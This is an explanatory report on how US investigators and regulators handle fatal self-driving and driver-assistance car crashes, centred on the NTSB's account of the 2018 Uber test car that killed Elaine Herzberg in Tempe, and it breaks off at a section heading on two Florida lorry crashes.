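# Self-driving cars after fatal crashes: what investigators could explain and how regulators decided on approval

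## Who approves a self-driving car, and who investigates when one kills someone?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a person. Companies have tested such cars on public roads since about 2009, and several now run taxi services with nobody behind the wheel. Many more people own cars with partial automation, which steers and holds a speed while the driver watches the road. Both kinds of car have been involved in fatal crashes. The first US death in a car using partial automation was in 2016, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

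After a self-driving car kills someone, investigators try to establish what happened and why, and regulators decide whether cars with the same software may stay on the road. In the United States, the best-known investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the vehicle regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The two agencies work under separate rules.

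### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers and regulators classify self-driving technology using six levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The levels are based on how much of the driving the system does and what it leaves to the human. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart from a public education campaign, explains the levels in plain words, with examples.

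| Level | SAE's name | What the person in the driver's seat does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drives, with help on steering or speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Drives and supervises constantly, with help on steering and speed together | Lane centring plus adaptive cruise control |
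| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does not drive, but must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does not drive; the system works only under limited conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does not drive, under any conditions | Driverless taxi that can go everywhere |

The important divide is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 up, the human is not driving while the feature is on, even when sitting in the driver's seat. SAE calls a Level 3 to 5 system an automated driving system, or ADS. NHTSA counts Level 2 systems as driver assistance, a looser use of the phrase than SAE's.

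Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system. It can steer through a city, but the person in the driver's seat must supervise it all the time. Waymo, a sister company of Google, uses an automated driving system (ADS) in its taxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in certain areas. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain.

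Two details of the SAE scheme matter after a crash. First, the level applies to whichever feature is on, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a car park. Second, the system's design determines the human's role, regardless of how the human behaves. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. If a car hits someone while a Level 2 feature is on, a human was by definition driving, so investigators ask early on what that human was doing and whether the car made inattention easy. With an ADS, there may be no human driver. Test cars don't fit neatly into either case, because companies often put a safety operator in the seat of a car whose software does all the driving.

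The phrase "self-driving" does not reflect this divide. The NTSB's *Automated Vehicles* points out that some sellers have used it to market cars that need a driver's constant attention. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) said that brand names such as Autopilot (Tesla), ProPilot (Nissan) and Pilot Assist (Volvo) can also confuse the public.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla over this. In December 2025 it ruled that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for features that need a driver (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot",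 and Tesla did so in time to keep both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

Tesla went further in Europe. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported in October that the company's websites there now offer "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its US site still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Dutch regulators had approved a more restrictive version of the system that April, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, said a car with it "is not self-driving".

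### How the software drives

Most automated driving software is a chain of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings many times a second. Perception software combines the readings, picks out objects and classifies each as a car, cyclist, pedestrian or something else. A prediction step estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a control step turns the plan into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. Driver assistance often uses a similar chain with fewer sensors.

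Suppose a man carries a ladder across a street at dusk, and the sensors return an odd shape, wide and low at one end. If the classifier labels it a pedestrian, the prediction step will project his path across the lane and the planner will slow the car. If the classifier labels it an unknown object, the prediction step may treat it as stationary, and the planner may not brake until the car is very close. The classifier's error can carry through the later steps in this way and cause the car to hit him, even if the brakes work perfectly and the planner follows its rules exactly.

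Perception is the step that relies most on trained models. A trained model is a component, usually a neural network, that learns its behaviour from a great many examples instead of following rules written by engineers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the right answers well enough. Nearly all modern systems recognise pedestrians this way because nobody has found a way to write rules describing what a pedestrian looks like in every light and posture. Prediction also relies heavily on trained models. Planning more often mixes learned parts with written rules, such as keeping a set distance from a cyclist, and control is mostly conventional engineering.

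The chain gives an investigator places to look. If the car logged what passed between the steps, an engineer can see that the perception software reported an unknown object at a certain moment, find the rule that applied to unknown objects, and work out why the car did not slow. The engineer gets stuck only at the trained model. The log shows the label, and the engineer can read all of the network's numbers, but they do not explain why the model produced that label.

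An end-to-end model merges the steps into one large network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path, or the steering and speed commands themselves. Developers can train the network to produce readable outputs as well, such as a map of the objects it has detected, but its driving output may not depend on that map in any way an engineer can trace. So there may be no mislabeled object for investigators to find, and no written rule that acted on the label.

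Regulators have found even the conventional chain hard to test from outside. NHTSA's voluntary guidance asked developers to consider how well a system detects, classifies and responds to objects, but included no procedure for checking this. Sumwalt conceded to the Senate that a "vision test" for an automated driving system would be hard to devise.

### Who does what

Governments let cars onto the road in two ways. Under self-certification, used in the US, a manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal safety standards and sells it without prior approval. NHTSA then buys cars from dealers and tests them to check compliance, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Under type approval, used in Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle or system before anyone may sell it. For example, RDW examined Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver assistance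 system, on a test track and public roads for more than a year and a half before approving it.

In the United States, therefore, no federal body ordinarily approves a self-driving car in advance. The country relies on bodies that can act once something has gone wrong, and on some state permits.

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it doesn't write standards or certify vehicles. It must investigate every civil aviation accident but chooses which highway crashes to investigate, and it chooses few. It gives two figures for the number of accidents it investigates each year outside aviation, about 60 on one web page and about 500 on another. By either figure, it investigates only a small fraction of the country's road crashes, which killed 36,560 people in 2018. It doesn't choose cases only by the number of deaths.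 In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two open cases involving automated driving systems, both nonfatal and both involving Waymo cars and schoolchildren. In Austin, a car passed a school bus that was picking up students, and in Santa Monica, a car struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone.

NHTSA sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

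States regulate drivers and the use of the roads, and many also issue permits for testing automated cars. This long-standing division between state and federal regulation assumes that the driver is distinct from the vehicle. Sumwalt argued that it fits test cars badly, because it may not be obvious whether the computer or the operator is in control, and both levels of government can then leave a risk uncovered. At the time of his testimony, 29 states had some policy on testing automated driving systems and 21 had no regulations on it. The 29 included Arizona, whose policy was thin.

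Police usually reach the scene first and look for offences. The NTSB does not investigate crime. If authorities determine that a crash was a criminal act, local police or the FBI take the lead. When police and the NTSB investigate the same road crash, the police must give the NTSB their results.

Courts decide who is guilty of a crime and who owes damages, which the NTSB may not do. A lawsuit can also reveal a company's internal documents, and NHTSA reads civil suits for signs of defects. But federal law keeps the NTSB's report on an accident out of evidence in a suit for damages, although litigants can use its investigators' factual reports.

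### An NTSB investigation, step by step

A highway case begins when the NTSB is notified of a crash and decides to launch an investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the director of the NTSB's Office of Highway Safety may order an investigation, and staff assess the first facts to judge how large the response should be. The NTSB usually decides at once, though its *The Investigative Process* allows for a later start when another authority's inquiry finds a serious safety problem. Investigators then go to the scene. The NTSB has the first right to the wreckage, and it alone decides when and how anyone tests evidence or extracts data. That control is very important when most of the evidence is in a car's computer.

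The investigator in charge can bring in outside organisations as "parties". A party's staff, activities or products must be connected with the crash, and it must supply people with technical expertise. In practice, this lets the manufacturer take part in the fact-finding. Lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers are not allowed to take part.

The NTSB uses this arrangement because its staff, which *The Party System* puts at about 400, is far too small to include a specialist on every maker's technology, and because sometimes only the company that wrote a driving system can decode its logs. The drawback is that the company whose product is under examination helps to collect the facts about it. Rules meant to limit this problem require parties to follow the NTSB's instructions, promptly hand over what they learn, and not release it before the NTSB does. A company that reviews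 its own procedures because of the crash must share the findings. A company that withholds information can be removed from the investigation, and the NTSB can subpoena evidence and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. These powers work best on records that investigators already know or suspect to exist.

About a month after the crash, the NTSB issues a preliminary report. It contains facts but no analysis or cause, and the NTSB's *Media Resources* warns journalists against guessing at a cause from it. Fact-gathering continues much longer. Each specialist group writes a factual report, the parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public case file called the docket. The NTSB may also hold a hearing where witnesses testify under oath. According to the NTSB, only its staff, its board members and the parties may ask questions there.

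After this point, the parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may submit their own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, which go into the docket, where anyone can compare the manufacturer's account with the official one. NTSB staff draft the report. The board members then debate and adopt it at a public meeting, where the parties may watch but not speak. In some cases, an office director approves it instead. The agency aims to finish within 12 to 24 months.

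The NTSB's report states a probable cause, which is a finding about how the crash happened and assigns no blame or legal liability. It also makes recommendations to those who could prevent future crashes, such as NHTSA, a state or a carmaker. Nobody has to follow them, and the NTSB can do little more than press for them. After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, involving a Tesla using driver assistance, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that such systems work only in the conditions their makers designed them for. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so. The NTSB marked the reply "unacceptable" and kept pressing.

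### A NHTSA defect investigation

NHTSA investigations start from a pattern more often than from a single crash. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation receives over 6,000 consumer complaints a month, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), along with regular manufacturer reports on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and faults in the field.

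Staff screen this material with a grid that plots how severe a fault is against how often it occurs, and that also accounts for whether the driver gets any warning. A potentially fatal fault reaches the red zone at the second of five frequency levels if it gives no warning, but only at the fourth if the driver can notice it. A perception error in driving software would normally count as a fault without warning. The method also counts incidents that seem to share the same failure, which is easier to judge for a snapped steering joint than for a trained model. If a model misses a lorry in low sun and another time misses a motorcycle in rain, it is hard to say whether these are the same failure or two different ones.

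If the evidence looks strong enough, the formal stages begin:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators send the manufacturer an information request and analyse the answer. NHTSA aims to finish within eight months.
2. In an engineering analysis, they test parts or vehicles, run surveys and may ask other manufacturers for comparable data. The target is 18 months. An older presentation by NHTSA allowed four months for the first stage and 12 for this one.
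3. If the evidence points to a safety defect and the company has still not acted, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the case, after which the agency sends a recall request letter.
4. If the company refuses, NHTSA can make an initial and then a final decision that a defect exists and order a recall. The Department of Justice can sue to enforce it.

Few cases get that far. A manufacturer must file a defect report with NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. Most companies announce a recall while the agency is still investigating, or before it has formally opened an investigation. In 2019 the agency processed 966 recalls and opened only 37 new investigations.

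The legal test is whether the defect poses an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one, so nobody has to know what causes the defect. If a car brakes unnecessarily, NHTSA can force a recall without learning what in the software causes the braking, though somebody then has to judge whether the repair has worked.

### Five levels of explanation

"Why did the car crash?" can mean several different questions, and an official report may fully answer some and not address others. A household example is enough to distinguish them, in which a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera drags a telephone off a table by its cable.

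1. *What did the machine do?* It drove over the cable, sucked it in and kept going.
2. *What did its software register?* The log shows an object ahead with the label "carpet fringe".
3. *Which design rule turned that into action?* The programmers had written that the machine should drive over carpet fringe at full power.
4. *Why did the trained model give that output?* Nobody at the company can say why its image classifier took a white cable for fringe.
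5. *Why did the company and the regulator let it run?* The maker never tried it on floors with loose cables, and no safety standard called for such a test.

Answering a question at one level does not answer it at the next. The owner who has read the log knows what the classifier put out, but not why. The questions can also be answered out of order. Someone could use the company's test records to show that it had never tried the machine near cables, and have the machine fixed or withdrawn on that ground, without examining how the classifier works. The repair can also be made at a different level from the fault. A new rule that stops the machine at anything thin and flexible would save the telephone without correcting the classifier.

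When investigators cannot answer a question, the trained model itself may be the reason. They can have every log and every number in the network and still find no explanation that a person could check.

Investigators may also lack data because the car never stored it or the crash destroyed it. After the Williston crash, the NTSB listed the need for more robust data recorders in automated vehicles as one of the safety issues.

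Somebody may also have the answer but keep it secret. A company can mark material it gives the NTSB as a trade secret. The NTSB may still publish the material if a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause depends on it, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. NHTSA removes confidential business information from the investigation files it puts online. Either agency may therefore understand much more than it makes public.

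These obstacles look similar to outsiders because each leaves the report without an explanation, but they need different remedies. A subpoena can obtain information that was kept secret, and a rule on data recorders can prevent future gaps in the logs. Neither helps when a trained model's own engineers do not know why it produced a given output.

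## What did investigators find when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, who was 49, died at the scene. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS had been doing all the driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety operator employed by Uber, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

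The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the technical detail on the driving software. Together they establish what the car did, what its software detected and which design rules determined how the car responded. They also largely explain why Uber and Arizona let the car operate, but not why the software kept changing how it classified Herzberg.

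The law article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, like some other commentary, places the car at SAE Level 3. The NTSB said the system was intended to be Level 4, since Uber had designed it to do the whole driving task on routes the company had mapped. Vasquez was in the car because the system was still in development.

### What the car did and what its software registered

Herzberg was crossing from left to right as the car approached. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on, at the next junction. The NTSB found that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The system tracked her from then until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

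| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | System or operator action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's path | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | None |
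| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Plans to slow for a turn (at 3.6) |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's path | Plans to steer past on the right |
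| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Recognises an emergency; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Ends suppression; sounds an alert; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun to slow earlier because the software had planned a gentle deceleration for a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

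At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the right, the direction she was walking, because it had just relabelled her as an unknown, stationary object.

Nearly all of this evidence came from Uber. The company gave the NTSB the data from the trip and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor output, which they used to build the timeline. The NTSB group that examined the software consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a technical adviser from Volvo. Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded the car's motion around the time of impact, and investigators found that this data agreed with Uber's. This supports the speeds in the table but not the labels and predicted paths, which only Uber's system had recorded.

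### The rules that kept the car from braking

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from a goal and a tracking history. The goal depended on how it had classified the object. For instance, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the software had already detected the object.

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her tracking history and treated her as a new object. Her earlier positions would have shown her moving across the road towards the car's lane, but after each change the software started again from a single position.

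An object in the "other" class received no goal either. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was already in the car's way. Under either kind of label, the software therefore failed to predict that Herzberg would cross the car's path. When it classed her as "other", it treated her as standing still in another lane. When it classed her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel up the next lane, alongside the car.

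The design also did not account for jaywalkers. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it did not start from the assumption that they might be crossing. According to the NTSB, it could still predict a mid-block crossing from a person's measured speed and direction, but only if it continually classified that person as a pedestrian.

Uber had further rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit on it makes the brakes come on gradually.

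When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert her when the second began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this "action suppression" to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and started to slow gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

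In Tempe, the software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response for one second. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, quoted in Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" while the computer was in control. The final report describes a narrower restriction, under which the system could brake firmly if that would avoid the crash altogether. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to a design that combined this delay with not braking for a crash the car could no longer avoid.

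### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have changed

A rough calculation shows how much each limit mattered. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second. Based on its recorded speeds over the last 1.2 seconds, it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. The calculation assumes that the road is level, the car goes straight, the brakes respond instantly to every command and Herzberg is at the same spot when the car arrives.

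If the car brakes at 7 m/s² from the first instant, its speed *v* when it reaches her is given by:

*v*² = 19.2² − (2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 56

That makes *v* about 7.5 m/s, or 17 mph.

Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration builds up from zero. After *t* seconds, the car's speed is 19.2 − 2.5*t*² and it has travelled 19.2*t* − 0.83*t*³ metres. It covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.25 seconds, before its deceleration reaches 7 m/s², and hits her at about 34 mph.

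The recorded speed was 39 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so a 34 mph impact has about three-quarters of the energy of the actual one, and a 17 mph impact has about a fifth. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped only a little, because the brakes would still have come on too slowly. After the crash, Uber ended the suppression and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the same method gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

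The software's 7 m/s² braking cap also mattered. Under that cap, the crash was unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact, but harder braking might have prevented it. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that stretch of road. At that rate, applied instantly, it would have stopped in about 20 metres, two metres short of Herzberg. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, which could have used up that margin, but any impact would have been slow.

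The assumption about Herzberg's position probably makes these results too pessimistic. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have arrived about half a second later, and she was walking out of its path.

### Why did the label keep changing?

Neither NTSB document explains why the classifier alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other. One passage in the final report appears to give a reason. It says the system failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* similarly reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

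That reading does not fit the analysis later in the final report, where the NTSB wrote that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. If so, the missing goal explains a wrong path but not a wrong label. The only explanation in the analysis for the wrong label is that "object identification is a challenging task for any ADS", which is true across the industry and does not distinguish this failure from any other.

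The two documents also don't show why the public file lacks an explanation of the classifier's outputs. They describe the sensors in detail but the classifier hardly at all, and they mention machine learning only in passing. The classifier may have been a trained model whose outputs Uber's own engineers could not explain. Uber may have had an explanation that did not reach the public file. Or the investigators may not have pursued the question because they had found enough in the design rules to account for the crash.

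In the last fifth of a second, the software had planned a gradual slowdown. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the car began it before Vasquez took the wheel, though this makes little difference to the outcome. The car lost 1.5 mph in the final 0.18 seconds, compared with 2.7 mph in the whole second before. That faster loss of speed would fit a slowdown that had started, but the car was already slowing for its turn, and the NTSB did not settle the question.

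Uber could make the classifier's errors less dangerous without knowing what had caused them. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, its software kept an object's tracking history even if the classification changed. It could also treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as intending to cross. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash as well as to prevent one.

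NTSB investigators asked Uber what difference the changes would have made in Tempe. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The car would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

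This is encouraging evidence about the repair, but it came from the company that had made the repair, and it is based on simulation, which has limits. The new version also contained changes beyond those Uber described to the NTSB, so the result does not show which changes made the difference. It also does not explain why the newer software recognised a pedestrian in the same data where the older software had found a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

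Uber also reported that the number of false alarms had not risen since it ended action suppression. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The Tempe tests had run at up to 45 mph. At that speed, a needless emergency stop is more dangerous and the software has less time to check a hazard.

### Why did Uber and Arizona let the car run?

The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little to protect the public from its software's failures. It did not fault Uber for testing imperfect software, since it expected any system in development to fail at times. Uber's software design did not account for people crossing mid-block, although this hazard was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators for such encounters, using motorised dummies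 on a closed course.

The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, a driver assistance feature that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. On Uber's test cars, this feature switched off whenever the ADS was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber resolved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority.

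Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo was testing its own product, and its model assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The pedestrian function was also specified only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at that moment.

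A physical test gives the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy crossing with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB was more cautious than Volvo, concluding that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

With City Safety off and hard braking restricted, preventing a crash depended on Vasquez. She had placed her own phone at the bottom of the centre console, and records from a streaming service show that her account played a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second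 before it.

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but its data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. *Death By Uber 1*, Marc Green's human factors analysis of the case, reports that she also maintained she was only listening to the programme and was watching a different phone, which carried Uber's work messages. The camera inside the car recorded the direction of her eyes but not the phone, so the footage alone cannot show what was on the screen.

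The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. This estimate is somewhat cautious because it leaves about two seconds for stopping, and a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed.

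The evidence on visibility is less exact. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Green calls the police tests misguided, and the officer was looking for a pedestrian at a much lower speed than the 44 mph at which the operator was supervising the car. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at night also found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough, and that the road was much easier to see than it looks in the car's dark video.

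The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising a system that usually works pay less attention to it. Research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring has found that people are poor at this kind of supervision and more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

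Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which made the job harder but allowed Uber to run more cars. A second person could have noticed Herzberg, and their presence might also have discouraged Vasquez from using her phone.

Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could have checked on its operators. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

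The NTSB traced these lapses to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations filled that role as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. IEEE Spectrum reported from the NTSB's files that staff instead had company norms such as "We have a bias for action and accountability".

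Arizona had not examined any of this. The governor's executive orders let companies test with a person in the car without getting a permit or submitting a safety plan. The state had an oversight committee for self-driving vehicles, but IEEE Spectrum reported that it met only twice and that nobody collected safety information from the companies. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB adopted its final report 20 months later, another developer could still have tested there exactly as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state review safety plans before allowing tests.

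### Probable cause, prosecution and blame

The NTSB's statement of probable cause attributes the crash to Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency. They also include Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, though investigators could not determine whether she failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. The statement does not specifically mention the software's loss of tracking history or its braking rules, which come under risk assessment.

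Prosecutors dealt with the company and the operator separately. Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out that she gave no reasons. Polk also thought the collision video was probably inaccurate, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

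The case then went back to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She faced up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

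Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after the crash. According to Fortune (2018), the settlement avoided a court precedent on liability for self-driving cars. In 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

Critics argue that the blame fell on the nearest human. CleanTechnica's *Uber's Deadly 2018 Autonomous Vehicle Crash Isn't Over Yet* (2022) applies the idea of a "moral crumple zone" to the case. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with limited control can absorb the blame and protect the system's designers. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, criticizes the NTSB on similar grounds. He agrees with its analysis that anyone's vigilance would decline after so many uneventful laps, but argues that the NTSB contradicted this analysis by naming the person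 whose vigilance declined in its probable cause.

Vasquez played a television programme for the whole trip while in charge of a car on a public road, which was more than a lapse of attention, since Uber had trained her and forbidden phones. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable". The NTSB also found that Uber's safety culture created the conditions for her distraction. In a concurring statement, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Uber's management had shown automation complacency too, by withdrawing the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well.

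The reply justifies holding Vasquez responsible, but it does not show that her conduct should rank above the company's. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's test suggest that City Safety might well have prevented it too, and Uber's own evidence indicates that better software would have. Each of these failures was necessary for the crash to happen as it did. The facts alone do not determine which of them is the "probable cause" and which merely contributed.

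The criminal cases did not settle the question either. Polk did not say in her letter whether she found Uber's engineering decisions reasonable, found them poor but not criminal, or thought the evidence could not prove a charge. The law professor Ryan Calo told Aarian Marshall of WIRED that a criminal case against Uber might have dealt with what it means to build faulty technology. Uber never faced one, and Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the evidence about the software in her case.

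## How did investigators explain fatal crashes in which a driver was meant to be watching?

The NTSB drew much of its evidence about driver assistance from five fatal crashes on US roads between 2016 and 2024. All five cars, three Teslas and two Fords, had driver assistance switched on, and none had an automated driving system (ADS). The drivers were ordinary people using a feature of a car on general sale, unlike the operator in Tempe, who also failed to watch the road but was a trained employee in a test car.

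| Crash | Speed at impact | What the car's software registered | What the driver was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 (Tesla Autopilot) | 74 mph | No sign of the lorry crossing ahead | Unknown; hands rarely on the wheel |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 (Tesla Autopilot) | 71 mph | No sign of the barrier it was steering towards | Probably playing a game on a phone |
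| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 (Tesla Autopilot) | About 69 mph | Gave no warning of the lorry crossing ahead | Unknown; hands off the wheel just before impact |
| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 (Ford BlueCruise) | 75 mph | Unknown; the recording failed | Looking mostly at the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 (Ford BlueCruise) | 72 mph | A stationary vehicle, 0.4 seconds before impact | Probably using a phone, while drunk |

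### Two lorries in Florida

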